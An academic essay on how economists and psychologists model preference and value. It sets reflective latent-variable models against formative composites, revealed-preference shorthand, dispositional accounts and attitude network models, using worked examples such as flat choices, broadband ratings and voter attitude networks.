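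A rent cut of about £36 would raise η by the same amount, so it should have the same effects on her choices and ratings. This proportionality applies to any causal-formative variable and is the model's main testable claim. Three reasons have nine effects on three indicators, but the model has only three weights and three loadings to account for them, or five free numbers once we fix the unit of η. The model fails if, say, sunlight matters more than commuting for her ratings but less than commuting for her choices.

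One such failure is preference reversal, in which people choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they turned down. This happens systematically for some kinds of options, so it is hard to explain as independent errors around a single preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, suggest that choosing and pricing involve different mental operations. If so, either the reasons influence at least one of the indicators without going through η, or there are two ηs.

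Hausman's account is structured roughly like a MIMIC model. Considerations shape the evaluation, which combines with beliefs to cause the choice. Because the evaluation is total, no consideration can affect the choice except through the evaluation. But his definition doesn't require people to add up considerations with fixed weights, and he doesn't expect economists to model how people weigh them.

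Hausman also allows no error between preference and choice. If Mara knows what is available and wavers between the flats from day to day, her evaluation must be changing. In the MIMIC model, this variation belongs in ζ, among the causes of the preference, not in the ε of her choice. Her ratings and reports can still have errors. Preference in Hausman's sense is therefore closer to U than to V. A choice is then an excellent indicator of what Mara prefers at that moment, but perhaps a poor indicator of any lasting preference.

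### The inner rational agent

Many economists want to judge policies by how well the policies satisfy people's preferences, so they need those preferences to last. Such judgments are difficult if preferences seem to change with irrelevant details. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students received a coffee mug and said at what prices they would sell it back. Others, the choosers, said at what prices they would take money instead of a mug. Both groups could go home with either a mug or the money, but the median value of a mug was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers.

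We could try to save a single preference by adding a bias to each way of asking:

7.12 = η + b_sell

3.12 = η + b_choose

We can work out from these equations that the biases differ by $4.00, but not what η is. The true value could be $3.12, with all of the bias in selling, or $7.12, with all of it in choosing, or $5.12, with a bias of $2.00 in each direction. Asking more students would not help us find η. We would need some other reason to think that one of the questions is unbiased.

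Behavioural welfare economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and look for the preferences a person would have revealed with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante and colleagues argue that it treats people as if each had an inner rational agent with perfectly consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. Economists can explain the distortions psychologically, but not the consistent preferences they assume lie underneath.

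They illustrate this with Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. The SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he could follow his inclination to take whichever is at the front without breaking any rule of good reasoning. If so, removing Joe's errors would not make his choices consistent.

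The same problem affects attempts to correct choices statistically. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a method for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor uses the patient's earlier answers about hypothetical gambles to estimate how much weight the patient gave to each probability, then replaces these weights with the true probabilities. But the patient had been told the true probabilities and could have repeated them if asked. Infante and colleagues conclude that such people choose as if they had the odds wrong, and that this is not evidence that they do. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, approximates people's choices, not their reasoning. This is also a difficulty for Dietrich and List, who want to infer real mental states from the success of such theories.

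In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions whether the attack succeeds. He argues that we can sometimes identify a person's underlying preference without supposing an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can say he really prefers fruit.

Infante and colleagues reply that the "inner agent" is only the assumed capacity to reach consistent preferences by reasoning without error, not a literal little person, and they think Hausman still relies on it. Joe regrets the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. He values both health and small pleasures, and he weighs them differently depending on what he is attending to. Asking him which regret reflects his true preference doesn't help, because his answer may also depend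 on where we ask him. Hausman seems right that some cases are easy, such as a shopper who pays more for an identical product because the price list is confusing. Joe's case is that easy only if he regrets the same choice in every setting.

Another reply drops the claim that the purified preference is already in Joe. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, suggests thinking of it instead as the preference he ought to have, given his desires and commitments, and would have if he were rational. This view doesn't require an inner agent. But she argues that it fails as a defense of purification, because a person's desires may be too vague to determine a unique preference.

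One of Thoma's examples is a choice between three flats: a small one with a medium commute, close to nature; a medium-sized one with a short commute, far from nature; and a large one with a long commute, a medium distance from nature. Someone who prefers whichever flat is better in more respects will prefer the medium-sized flat to the small one, the large one to the medium-sized one, and the small one to the large one. These preferences form a cycle, so no assignment of utilities to the flats can reproduce them. Reversing any one of them restores consistency, but each reversal puts a different flat at the top. Thoma grants that rationality requires the person to settle on a consistent ranking, but until they do, there may be no fact about which ranking is theirs.

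The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that can be filled in only one way from gaps that can be filled in several. Purification works for the first kind, where more information or reflection would reveal what the person prefers. Joe and the flat hunter may have gaps of the second kind.

All of this is consistent with mentalism. Joe does weigh health against pleasure at the counter, and the result can cause him to take the cake. The objection is to the further claim that one stable preference causes both his choice at the counter and his regret at the mirror. A reflective model depends on that claim if it treats the choice and the regret as indicators of the same η, but not if it has a separate η for each occasion. However, the more often η changes, the less we can infer from one choice about the next.

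Economists who need consistent preferences can also construct them, which Infante and colleagues call regularisation. An economist modelling unemployment may give every job seeker one home address, although some have two and others have none, without claiming to have discovered where they really live. Similarly, a doctor could construct a consistent utility function from a patient's inconsistent answers because the decision requires one, without claiming that it was already in the patient's mind.

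## Preference and value as summaries of their indicators

Two formative views treat preference as a composite, as a doctor does when constructing a utility function from a patient's answers without claiming that it was ever in the patient's mind. The views differ in what they combine. In the first, a preference is shorthand for a pattern of choices, so the components are the choices. In the second, the value of something to a person is a total of its good and bad points, so the components are its attributes or the person's ratings of them.

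The two views can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Suppose the bright flat has the higher total score on everything Mara says matters to her, but she would sign for the dark one whenever both were on offer. She prefers the dark flat on the first view, whatever her reasons, but values the bright one more on the second.

### Preference as shorthand for choices

Gul and Pesendorfer wrote *The case for mindless economics* in response to neuroeconomics, a field that brings psychology and brain science into economics. They examine its claim that evidence about people's bodies and minds can count for or against an economic model. They also examine its claim that economists should judge welfare by "true utility", which concerns what makes people happy, instead of "choice utility", which represents what they choose.

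A blog post, *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), reproduces the core of Gul and Pesendorfer's argument against the first claim. They argue that economic data consist of choices. Many economic models include a coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how strongly someone avoids gambles. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that no physiological examination could identify it, because "it can only be revealed through choice behavior". They also argue that when someone proposes a new theory because of other kinds of evidence, either the theory predicts new choices, so economists can test it against choices, or the change is vacuous.

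The second half of the dilemma works only if economic theories are solely about choices, which Dietrich and List deny. Gul and Pesendorfer also seem to conflate what a theory is about with what counts as evidence for it.

In *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, Clarke separates these two questions. He lists seven doctrines that economists have inherited from positivism, roughly the view that science should stick to what we can observe. He defends only one without reservation, that the preferences in economic models are shorthand for choices. He denies both that choices are the only evidence for such models and that economists can observe choices without relying on any theory.

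Clarke defines a technical notion, T-preference. Eve weakly T-prefers x to y if there is some circumstance in which she would choose to receive x for certain when y is also on the menu. She may be indifferent between the two, hence "weakly", and the circumstance may be one that will never arise. An economist who accepts a model in which Eve prefers lobster to steak need only believe that she T-prefers lobster to steak.

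Scientists often accept a model without believing it literally. A physicist may use an equation for a frictionless slope to predict how a ball will roll, while believing only that the friction is negligible. Clarke also compares preferences to the blue line between London and Bristol on a map, which represents a motorway without implying that the motorway is a blue line. Similarly, Clarke's behaviourism applies only to economic models, so Eve may have a real mental preference that causes her choices even if the economist's model isn't about it.

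### From choices to a utility function

Suppose Eve chooses from menus that can include lobster, steak and salad. She would take lobster whenever it is on the menu, and steak whenever there is steak but no lobster. Four possible menus have more than one dish, namely the three pairs and the full set. Her choices from these menus fit only one strict ranking, with lobster first, steak second and salad last.

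Her choices could easily fit no ranking. If she takes one dish from each menu, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3, or 24, possible patterns of choice. Three dishes have only six strict rankings, so 18 of the patterns fit none of them. For example, she might take lobster over steak, steak over salad and salad over lobster. An economist who gives Eve a ranking therefore makes a substantive claim about her choices, though not about her mind.

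Clarke expresses this claim as the weak axiom. Suppose Eve would in some circumstance choose x when y is available, and would in some circumstance choose y from a menu M that also contains x. Then there must be a circumstance in which she would choose x from M. Sen's dinner guest violates the axiom by taking the medium apple from a larger selection that includes the small one, but always taking the small one when only those two are left.

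We can turn Eve's choices into a utility function by counting, for each dish, how many of the others she would choose it over. Lobster gets 2, steak gets 1 and salad gets 0. This count is a composite in the strict sense, because each pairwise choice is an indicator with a value of 1 or 0, every weight is 1, and there is no residual. On all four menus, Eve takes the dish with the highest number.

The numbers represent her choices without causing them. We calculated them from the choices, and 100, 7 and −3 would represent the same choices equally well. On this view, we can't explain why she took lobster over steak by citing lobster's higher utility, because that choice is one of those we counted to give lobster its 2. We can still use the numbers to predict a choice we left out of the count, such as her choice from the full menu. If her pairwise choices formed a cycle, every dish would get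 1, and we could still calculate the composite, but it would no longer show which dish she takes.

The shorthand is more useful when there are more options. Ten dishes make 1,013 menus of two or more, and a single ranking gives Eve's choice from each. But nobody will offer Eve all those menus, so the economist has to infer most of the composite from a few observed choices and may get it wrong. A preference is therefore partly unobserved even if it consists only of choices.

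Clarke's definition of T-preferences must also specify which imaginary circumstances count. He excludes far-fetched ones, and he counts a circumstance as not too far-fetched if Eve's ordinary, mental preferences would be the same in it as they actually are. He acknowledges that his definition therefore depends on mental preferences. Clarke accepts that people have mental preferences, so this is a problem only for those who hope to replace them with patterns of choice.

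### What the shorthand leaves out

Clarke uses an imaginary experiment to show that a model of choices can be tested with other evidence. For a year, researchers repeatedly offer twenty people two bundles of Coke and Pepsi. Each person turns out to choose the bundle with the higher value of

a·ln(cans of Coke) + (1 − a)·ln(cans of Pepsi)

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that differs from person to person. Conor's a is 2/3 and Rose's is 1/4. If we offer them either nine Cokes and one Pepsi or four of each, Conor takes the first bundle, which scores 1.46 for him against 1.39. Rose takes the second, because the first scores only 0.55 for her and the second again scores 1.39.

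The researchers then discover that a person's skin response while drinking Coke predicts their value of a very well. They can now estimate a for a thousand people without running a year-long experiment on each. The model is still only about choices, but physiological data count as evidence for it. If a similar correlation held for gambles, a physiological examination could help identify someone's risk aversion, contrary to what Gul and Pesendorfer say.

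If the skin response did predict a person's choices, an obvious explanation would be that something about the person, perhaps how much they like Coke, affects both. Clarke's economist can use the correlation without explaining it, but a mentalist will reasonably see it as a hint of a common cause.

The shorthand view protects the model from one kind of criticism. If a psychologist objects that people rarely choose what they desire most, so *a* can't measure how strongly they desire Coke, the researchers can reply that they never said it did. Clarke wants this protection because a model can accurately predict what someone buys even if it misdescribes their mind. He imagines Adam, who strongly prefers films to kitchenware but sometimes buys kitchenware compulsively, although he has no use for it and doesn't enjoy it. A model that exaggerates his preference for kitchenware may predict his spending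 accurately. Clarke thinks an economist should accept the model for predicting how prices and taxes affect Adam's purchases, but reject it as a description of his psychology.

This seems right, but it means that economists can't use the shorthand to show that the saucepans are good for Adam, though they can use it to forecast the effect of a tax on saucepans. Bernheim (2008) describes an approach to welfare, developed with Antonio Rangel, that is defined directly in terms of choice. If we applied this approach to everything Adam buys, the kitchenware would count as a benefit to him. To avoid this, we would need a reason to disregard his compulsive purchases, and the natural one is that he doesn't want what he is buying.

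The philosopher Julian Reiss objects to the shorthand view on the grounds that people choose inattentively or on false beliefs, so their choices often violate the weak axiom. Clarke replies that the same mistakes also stop people from maximising their mental preferences. If the standard model is false on both readings, its falsity is no reason to favour the mentalist reading.

### Value as a total of benefits and sacrifices

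Marketing researchers often think of the value customers see in a product as what they get, such as quality and good service, minus what they give up, such as money, time and effort. Decision analysts use weighted sums of attributes, like the one for Mara's flats, to help people choose between options.

Suppose a broadband company asks its customers to rate the quality of the connection, the helpfulness of its staff and the burden of the price, each from 0 to 10. It then calculates

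value = 0.5 × quality + 0.3 × service − 0.2 × burden

Priya rates the components 8, 4 and 6, so her total is 4.0 + 1.2 − 1.2 = 4.0. Tom rates them 5, 7 and 3, so his total is 2.5 + 2.1 − 0.6 = 4.0. They get the same value from the company on this measure, although their ratings differ on every component.

Two people with the same level of a reflective variable can also answer every question differently, but the model treats these differences as error because both people have the same expected answer to each question. Priya and Tom differ because they have had different experiences of the company, and it would have to do different things to please them, but the total leaves out this information.

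The tie also depends on the weights. If quality and service each had a weight of 0.4, Priya's total would be 3.6 and Tom's would be 4.2. Kruasom notes that changing the weights in a composite changes the meaning of the variable as well as its value. A decision analyst can ask a client to choose the weights, and can then defend them as an expression of the client's priorities. The broadband company can't defend its weights this way unless it asks its customers, who may want different weights.

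Marketing researchers disagree about which model to use. Wolfgang Ulaga and Andreas Eggert model the value that companies get from their business relationships formatively, while Baxter and Sheelagh Matear had earlier modelled it reflectively. In *Reflective and Formative Metrics of Relationship Value*, Baxter argues that the two pairs of researchers are asking different questions. He illustrates this with customer equity management, which is how a firm manages the long-term worth of its customers. A firm's analysis, strategy and actions form the variable if the term refers to their outcome, but reflect it if the term refers to the firm's propensity to manage its customers well.

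The same could be true of the broadband ratings. "Perceived value" could be the sum of Priya's experiences, or a general opinion of the company that affects how she rates everything about it. If her opinion is high enough, even the price may feel like less of a burden.

Baxter reports that researchers who assume a reflective model drop items that correlate weakly with the rest, while those who assume a formative model drop items that correlate strongly. If customers' complaints about price are unrelated to their views on quality and service, a researcher who assumes a reflective model could drop price from a measure of value for money.

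Baxter goes too far in suggesting that estimates are correct by definition once the researcher has defined the variable clearly and matched the model and the questions to the definition. Deciding to study customers' general opinion of a company doesn't make that opinion exist or cause their ratings. Good statistical fit doesn't settle this either. Baxter discusses a formative model of the value of a service, with sacrifice as one of its dimensions, that fitted well. But it was compared with a reflective model that had only one dimension, so it may have done better because it had more dimensions, not because its causal direction was right.

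### When the outcome determines the weights

Rhemtulla and colleagues point out that even complete data on every component would be compatible with infinitely many ways of combining them. Researchers therefore have to choose the weights that best predict some set of outcomes, unless someone has set the weights in advance.

Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, argue that formative variables are especially vulnerable to interpretational confounding, in which the meaning a variable gets from the estimates differs from the meaning the researcher gave it beforehand. The sociologist David Heise had noticed the underlying problem in 1972. He observed that a formative variable is "the composite that best predicts the dependent variable in the analysis", so its meaning depends on that dependent variable as much as on the indicators.

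Suppose the broadband company combines its ratings into one score for benefits and another for sacrifices. The scores are standardized and uncorrelated. One team studies which customers renew their contracts and finds that benefits have an effect of 0.2 and sacrifices an effect of −0.6. Another team studies which customers recommend the company to friends and finds effects of 0.6 and −0.2. Each team uses its own estimates as weights and calls the result "perceived value". The first team's variable depends mostly on sacrifices and the second's mostly on benefits. The two variables correlate at only 0.6, so they share 36 per cent of their variance.

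Bollen (2007) replies that the problem comes from a misspecified model, not from the type of indicator. The broadband figures violate the proportionality expected of indicators that act through a single variable, so no such variable exists, and a model that includes one is wrong. Confounding goes unnoticed when the model has too few outcomes to reveal this error. Bainter and Bollen (2014) support this with a simulation in which the coefficients of causal indicators were stable across correctly specified models.

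Bollen and Bauldry suggest that the two sides are partly talking about different things. Howell and colleagues describe composites, whose weights may change with the outcome, while Bollen describes causal indicators, whose coefficients should change no more than chance would explain.

Rhemtulla and colleagues accept the result of the simulation but think causal indicators shouldn't be described as measuring anything. The variable is identified by its effects, though not every outcome is a suitable effect indicator. Two differently worded questions about whether the service is worth having would be reasonable effect indicators of perceived value, since the answers should be independent once we know how much value the customer perceives. Renewals and recommendations are less suitable, because a customer whose sister works for the company may renew and recommend the service whatever they think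 of it. If a model forces these two outcomes to be independent given "value", that variable will absorb the sister's influence.

Some evidence suggests that this matters for value in practice. Baxter describes a study by Michael Brady and colleagues in which the components of service value affected customers' intentions directly as well as through the value variable. These direct effects are a problem if value is meant to be a single judgement on which customers act, but they are unsurprising if value is an analyst's summary.

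The argument from confounding has little force against preference as shorthand, because Eve's ranking comes from her choices, without weights tuned by an economist to some further outcome. A related problem does arise when economists estimate a number such as a from one set of choices and apply it to another. Conor's a describes how he trades Coke against Pepsi. If an economist calls it his "taste for sweet drinks", the name covers many choices that the experiment did not test.

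A composite of weighted attributes avoids confounding only if someone fixes the weights in advance. An analyst who infers Mara's weights from her choices of flats gets the composite that best predicts those choices, while one who infers them from the rents she offers gets the composite that best predicts the rents. Preference reversals suggest that the two composites could differ substantially, so calling either "her values" would be premature. Asking Mara for the weights avoids this problem, but she may work them out only when asked, as some researchers suspect people do with their attitudes to risk.

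### Is formative measurement a fallacy?

Edwards argues more broadly against formative measurement. He compares a formative variable to a badly written survey question that asks for one rating of an employee's performance, dedication and helpfulness. We can't tell from a low rating which of the three is lacking. Knowing how each component is weighted doesn't fully solve the problem, because the variance of the total also depends on how much people differ on each component.

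Suppose the three ratings in the broadband formula are uncorrelated, and that quality and service each have a standard deviation of 2. If customers in one town differ little in how burdensome they find the price, with a standard deviation of 1, the burden accounts for 3 per cent of the variance in value. In a second town with more varied incomes, where the standard deviation is 4, it accounts for 32 per cent. Differences in "value" therefore reflect price much more in the second town, even though the formula is the same.

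This is a good reason not to use such a total to explain why customers leave, but a much weaker reason not to use one to make a decision. Mara can rent only one flat, so she has to trade light against distance, and a weighted sum makes the trade-off explicit. Edwards's survey question is bad partly because each respondent applies weights that nobody else can see. The objection hardly applies to Eve's ranking, since every component is a choice among the same dishes.

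Edwards also objects that formative models leave out errors in the indicators, which is unrealistic for ratings. He proposes treating quality, service and burden as latent variables that influence value, each measured by several reflective questions. For a decision analyst working with rents and travel times, the errors may be too small to justify the extra modeling.

Errors are harder to define for revealed preference. If a waiter writes down steak when Eve ordered lobster, the data contain a mistake. But if Eve orders steak because she is tired and confuses the two, she has still chosen steak. A mentalist can say that the order misrepresents her preference. An economist who uses "preference" as shorthand for choices can say only that the order is unlike her other choices, or that she would choose differently when rested.

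Edwards's most fundamental objection is that indicators can't cause a variable that is made up of them, because a cause and its effect must be distinct. He also points out that the score a researcher records is not what has effects. If the company records Tom's rating incorrectly, Tom doesn't become any less satisfied. Both points are correct, and the first applies to both kinds of summary. Eve's choice of lobster over steak is part of her T-preference for lobster and doesn't cause it, just as the 2.5 points for quality are part of Tom's total and don't cause it.

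Defenders of composites can accept this. They can read the arrows in the diagram as instructions for calculating the variable and stop claiming to measure something. Edwards suggests that in such cases researchers should drop the variable and analyse its components together. The broadband company could reasonably do this, since the separate ratings predict renewals just as well. The suggestion makes less sense for Eve, who would have to replace a ranking of ten dishes with a list of 1,013 choices, or for a client who has to pick one option and will still want the totals.

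Bollen and Diamantopoulos defend causal-formative variables, which they say critics fail to distinguish from composites. They also argue that some of the problems critics raise affect all indicators. A reflective model can be confounded if its structure is wrong, and reflective questions also contain errors. In their view, researchers should use theory to decide whether an indicator is a cause or an effect.

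This answers the objection about parts and wholes. A slow connection can cause Tom to form a poor overall opinion of the company, because the connection and the opinion are distinct. The same is true of Mara's preference for a flat if the light in it helps cause that preference. But the opinion and the preference are then states of mind, not summaries, and we need their effects to identify them. In that respect, Bollen and Diamantopoulos are closer to the mentalists than to Gul and Pesendorfer.

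Howell and colleagues advise researchers to use reflective measures whenever possible. This advice does not clearly apply to Eve's T-preferences, because there is nothing behind her choices for other questions to measure. The company could apply it to perceived value by asking Priya and Tom, in several ways, how good a deal they think they are getting. If the formula describes a judgement that customers really make, Priya and Tom should give about the same answers, because both have a total of 4.0. If Priya's answers are consistently much lower than Tom's, the formula does not accurately describe what they think, although the company could still use it as a scoring rule.

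## Preference as a disposition or a network

The philosopher Francesco Guala (2019) argues in *Preferences: neither behavioural nor mental* that a preference is a disposition, like the solubility of salt, and that very different mechanisms can underlie it. He rejects both the mentalist view that preferences are located in a person's mind and the behaviourist view that they are located in the person's choices. Psychologists who use network models think a person's evaluations can act on one another directly. They therefore reject the assumption, shared by reflective and formative models, that evaluations need a further variable as their cause or product.

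### One preference, many mechanisms

On Guala's definition, a system has a disposition to do B in circumstances C if its causal properties make it do B whenever C occurs. He writes this as

C [+ causal basis] → B

Salt dissolves (B) when someone puts it in water (C). Chemists know the causal basis, which is that the salt separates into ions, but a cook can rely on the disposition without knowing any chemistry. The brackets mean that we can leave the basis out.

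For preferences, C has to include beliefs, because Mara will sign for the dark flat if she wrongly believes the bright one is taken. An economist can't replace the beliefs in C with facts about behaviour, since inferring beliefs from behaviour requires already knowing the preferences. Guala therefore calls preferences belief-dependent dispositions, a phrase he takes from Hausman.

So far a mentalist can agree. Guala argues against mentalism by appealing to multiple realisation, the idea that different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. In his example, pepperoni pizza once made a man called Tony ill, and Tony has since refused it three times. The first time, he refused because of a gut reaction. The second time, his stomach was calm, but he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza. The third time, he refused out of habit. Guala holds that we can still correctly say Tony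 has one preference.

All three of Tony's mechanisms are psychological, as Guala accepts. To find a preference without a psychological basis, he compares a car buyer with a university hiring committee. Like the flat hunter in Thoma's example, the buyer picks whichever of two options is better in more respects, and ends up with preferences that form a cycle. The committee has three members, who rank the candidates as follows:

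- Smith, Jones, Brown
- Brown, Smith, Jones
- Jones, Brown, Smith

University rules require a majority vote on each pair. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences form the same kind of cycle as the buyer's, but the buyer's cycle comes from a shortcut to save effort, whereas every committee member has a consistent ranking. Describing the options differently might therefore help the buyer, but the university would have to change its voting rules to help the committee.

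Guala points out that scientists routinely apply choice theory to groups and animals. Economists assign preferences to households, including ones whose members disagree. Biologists have found that laboratory mice working for different kinds of water follow a well-defined demand curve, and that hermit crabs given electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. No single psychological theory is likely to cover households, animals and individual people. Guala concludes that "preference" is an abstract term like "force" in physics, and that each science has to find out what realises preferences in its own domain.

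Guala also argues that psychologists of decision-making use the term in this way. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. If losses count double, someone will refuse an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100. The curve relating money to value describes what the person would choose. Kahneman and Tversky explain its shape by how people simplify gambles before evaluating them. On Guala's reading, psychology explains preferences, which in turn explain choices, so economists can use preferences to explain choices and leave psychologists to explain the preferences.

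### Hausman's response

In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) accepts Guala's point about committees, animals and robots. He now limits his account, on which a preference is a total evaluation of the options, to human preferences. But he also argues, in reply to Thoma, that a disposition to choose toast over bran flakes if one believed both were available is a mental preference. If he is right, human preferences can be dispositions and still be mental.

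Mentalists could avoid even the concession by adopting functionalism. Functionalists such as Dietrich and List identify mental states by the role they play, so a committee could have mental states too. Guala replies that this would matter to science only if one theory of the mental could explain the preferences of people, committees and crabs alike. He also thinks the functionalist argument misses what economists disagree about, which is how much psychology their theories need.

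For human preferences, Hausman seems to have lost very little. But Tony's case is a problem for the reflective model even though everything in it is mental. Suppose a chef convinces Tony that the pepperoni is safe. This should undermine his reasoned refusal but might not affect his gut reaction or his habit. The three refusals manifest one disposition, yet they don't respond together as indicators of a single η should. We could call the original illness their common cause, but it is a past event, not Tony's preference.

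The dispositional view therefore makes no general prediction about what happens to a person's other evaluations when one changes, because that depends on the causal basis, which the view leaves open by design.

### Whether a disposition explains anything

A preference explains a choice by showing which changes in the circumstances would have altered it. Saying that Tony eats at a restaurant called Pizza Vesuvio because he is disposed to eat there may seem no better than the explanation Molière mocked, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Guala agrees that a disposition does not show how a choice comes about. But we can also infer from Tony's preference that he might go elsewhere if Vesuvio charged five dollars more for his favourite pizza. By contrast, choice theory can't explain a cocaine habit that no change in price would affect.

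Mentalists may want an inner state that does more than this. In *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, Clarke agrees with Guala that the line between mental and behavioural accounts is not sharp, and he raises a difficulty for anyone who tries to draw it by role alone. Suppose we say that Eve's friends affect her utility for Aerosmith songs, which affects what she chooses to hear. If any collection of brain states can count as a utility, we can gather the states that her friends cause and that lead her to choose Aerosmith, and label the collection "high utility". The hypothesis about her utility then adds nothing to the claim that Eve's friends affect her choices.

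Positing utility adds something only if we insist that utility is a genuine variable. Clarke's example of a doubtful variable is one whose values are "red solid or blue liquid" and "blue solid or red liquid". He thinks that requiring utility to be a genuine variable commits economists to risky claims about the brain. Anyone who uses a reflective model of preference has to take a risk of this kind, because the model treats preference as a common cause, and a miscellaneous collection of states is not a common cause.

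Thoma recommends first describing the patterns in people's choices and then asking which mental states explain them. She expects that these states will usually be partial evaluations, of aspects of the options. Mara might like the light in one flat and dread the commute, without any overall evaluation that causes her choice. Network models describe how partial evaluations could come to agree with one another.

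### Correlations without a common cause

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the correlations Spearman attributed to general intelligence could arise without a common cause. In their mutualism model, abilities help each other to grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to follow arguments, and following arguments teaches the child new words. In a version with two abilities, growth stops when

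x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂

x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

Here K is the level an ability would reach by itself, and m is how much each ability benefits from the other. If K₁ and K₂ are independent and have the same variance across children, the final abilities have a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²), even though nothing in the model corresponds to general intelligence. When m is 0.3, the correlation is 0.55. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) describes how psychologists have extended the idea to psychiatric symptoms and attitudes.

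### The Causal Attitude Network model

In *Toward a Formalized Account of Attitudes*, Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2016) apply this approach to what people think of a person or thing. The nodes of their Causal Attitude Network are evaluative reactions, which include beliefs, feelings and behaviour, and the links are influences between them. Some links are ordinary causal effects, such as when believing snakes are dangerous makes someone fear them. Others come from a general pressure towards consistency, so two favourable reactions usually support each other, while a favourable and an unfavourable one usually inhibit each other.

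Their main example is Bob, who forms an opinion of Barack Obama during the 2008 election campaign. He first thinks that Obama is honest, then that he is moral and cares about people like Bob. Later he decides that Obama is intelligent, competent and a good leader. He begins to feel hopeful, puts a sticker on his car and votes for Obama. These reactions then help to sustain one another.

The model treats each reaction x as either endorsed (1) or not endorsed (−1). Every combination of reactions has an energy:

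H = −Σ τᵢxᵢ − Σ ωᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The threshold τ (tau) is Bob's tendency to endorse a reaction regardless of the others, and ω (omega) is the strength of the link between two reactions. The second sum counts each pair once. Combinations that fit the thresholds and links have low energy H, and a combination's probability is proportional to e^−H. This is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets.

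To see how the network settles, suppose Bob reconsiders one reaction at a time. He endorses reaction i with a probability of

1 / (1 + e^−2(τᵢ + Σωᵢⱼxⱼ))

where the sum covers the reactions linked to i. Take the beliefs that Obama is competent, intelligent and a good leader, with thresholds of 0.3 and links of 0.5. If Bob endorses the other two beliefs, he will endorse competence with a probability of 93 per cent. If he rejects both, the probability is 20 per cent. Consistent combinations therefore tend to last. In the long run Bob endorses all three beliefs 66 per cent of the time and rejects all three 11 per cent of the time, leaving 23 per cent for the six mixed combinations.

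Now suppose an opponent's advertisement lowers the threshold for competence to −0.3. Dalege and colleagues calculate that Bob is still most likely to endorse all three beliefs (44 per cent). He is more likely to reject all three (24 per cent) than to reject competence alone (11 per cent). The probability that he thinks Obama is a good leader falls from 79 to 65 per cent, although the advertisement didn't mention leadership. If Bob learned something that made it impossible to think Obama competent, that probability would fall to 36 per cent.

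In a reflective model, an intervention that changes only one answer leaves the others unchanged. This is the clearest difference between reflective and network models, since *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) notes that data produced by a common cause can also yield a meaningful network.

Stronger links also make an attitude harder to change, but when it does change, it tends to change as a whole. If we keep the lowered threshold and reduce the links to 0.1, Bob rejects competence 62 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent if the links are 1. When he does reject it, he also rejects the other two beliefs 18 per cent of the time in the weak network and 89 per cent of the time in the strong one.

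### The case for the network

Dalege and colleagues have two main objections to treating an attitude as a reflective variable. First, the reflective model assumes local independence, which rules out direct effects between indicators, but decades of research on cognitive consistency suggest that people adjust their beliefs and feelings to fit each other. Second, the model implies that all the indicators change together when the latent variable changes, which makes ambivalence hard to explain. Dalege and colleagues set aside the formative model because it makes no assumptions about how indicators correlate, so it can't explain why people who think a candidate is honest also tend to feel hopeful about them.

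The first objection is stronger than the second. With separate latent variables for positive and negative reactions, a reflective model can accommodate someone who both admires and fears a politician. It is harder to accommodate a case where the admiration itself reduces the fear.

Their first test used a survey of 2,257 Americans during the 1984 presidential election. They estimated networks of 22 judgments and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, and looked for a "small-world" structure, in which a few shortcuts join tight clusters of nodes. An index of this structure was 1.16 for Reagan and 1.25 for Mondale, slightly above the upper limits of 1.13 and 1.19 for random networks. Negative feelings formed one of the clusters. These results fit the model, but separate latent variables would also produce clusters.

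In *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions*, Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues (2017) tested whether strongly connected attitudes predict behaviour better. They used data from 16,988 participants in surveys of the elections from 1980 to 2012, and built 20 networks, each made up of ten reactions (beliefs and feelings) to one candidate. They measured connectivity by the average length of the shortest path between reactions, which is lower when the links are stronger. Path length correlated at −0.95 with how well the sum of the ten reactions predicted votes. Within networks, more central reactions also predicted votes better, with a correlation of 0.70.

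The network model predicted both of these impressive correlations, but a common cause could also produce them. In a reflective model with the vote as one more indicator, the reactions with the highest loadings would be both the most central and the best predictors of the vote. If some candidates divided voters more sharply than others, the reactions to them would correlate more strongly with one another and with the vote. The links in these networks were simple correlations between answers across different people, so they don't show that changing one of Bob's beliefs would change another.

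An experiment could test this by changing one belief and measuring the rest, but researchers would have to make sure they had not changed the person's general opinion directly.

### What the preference would be

Dalege and colleagues identify an attitude with the whole system of reactions and the links between them. A preference is comparative, so Mara's would presumably involve a network for each flat, or a single network with nodes such as "the bright flat feels more like home". Dalege and colleagues suggest measuring a network's overall state by summing the reactions. That sum is a composite, but unlike the formative equation, the network also explains why its components tend to agree.

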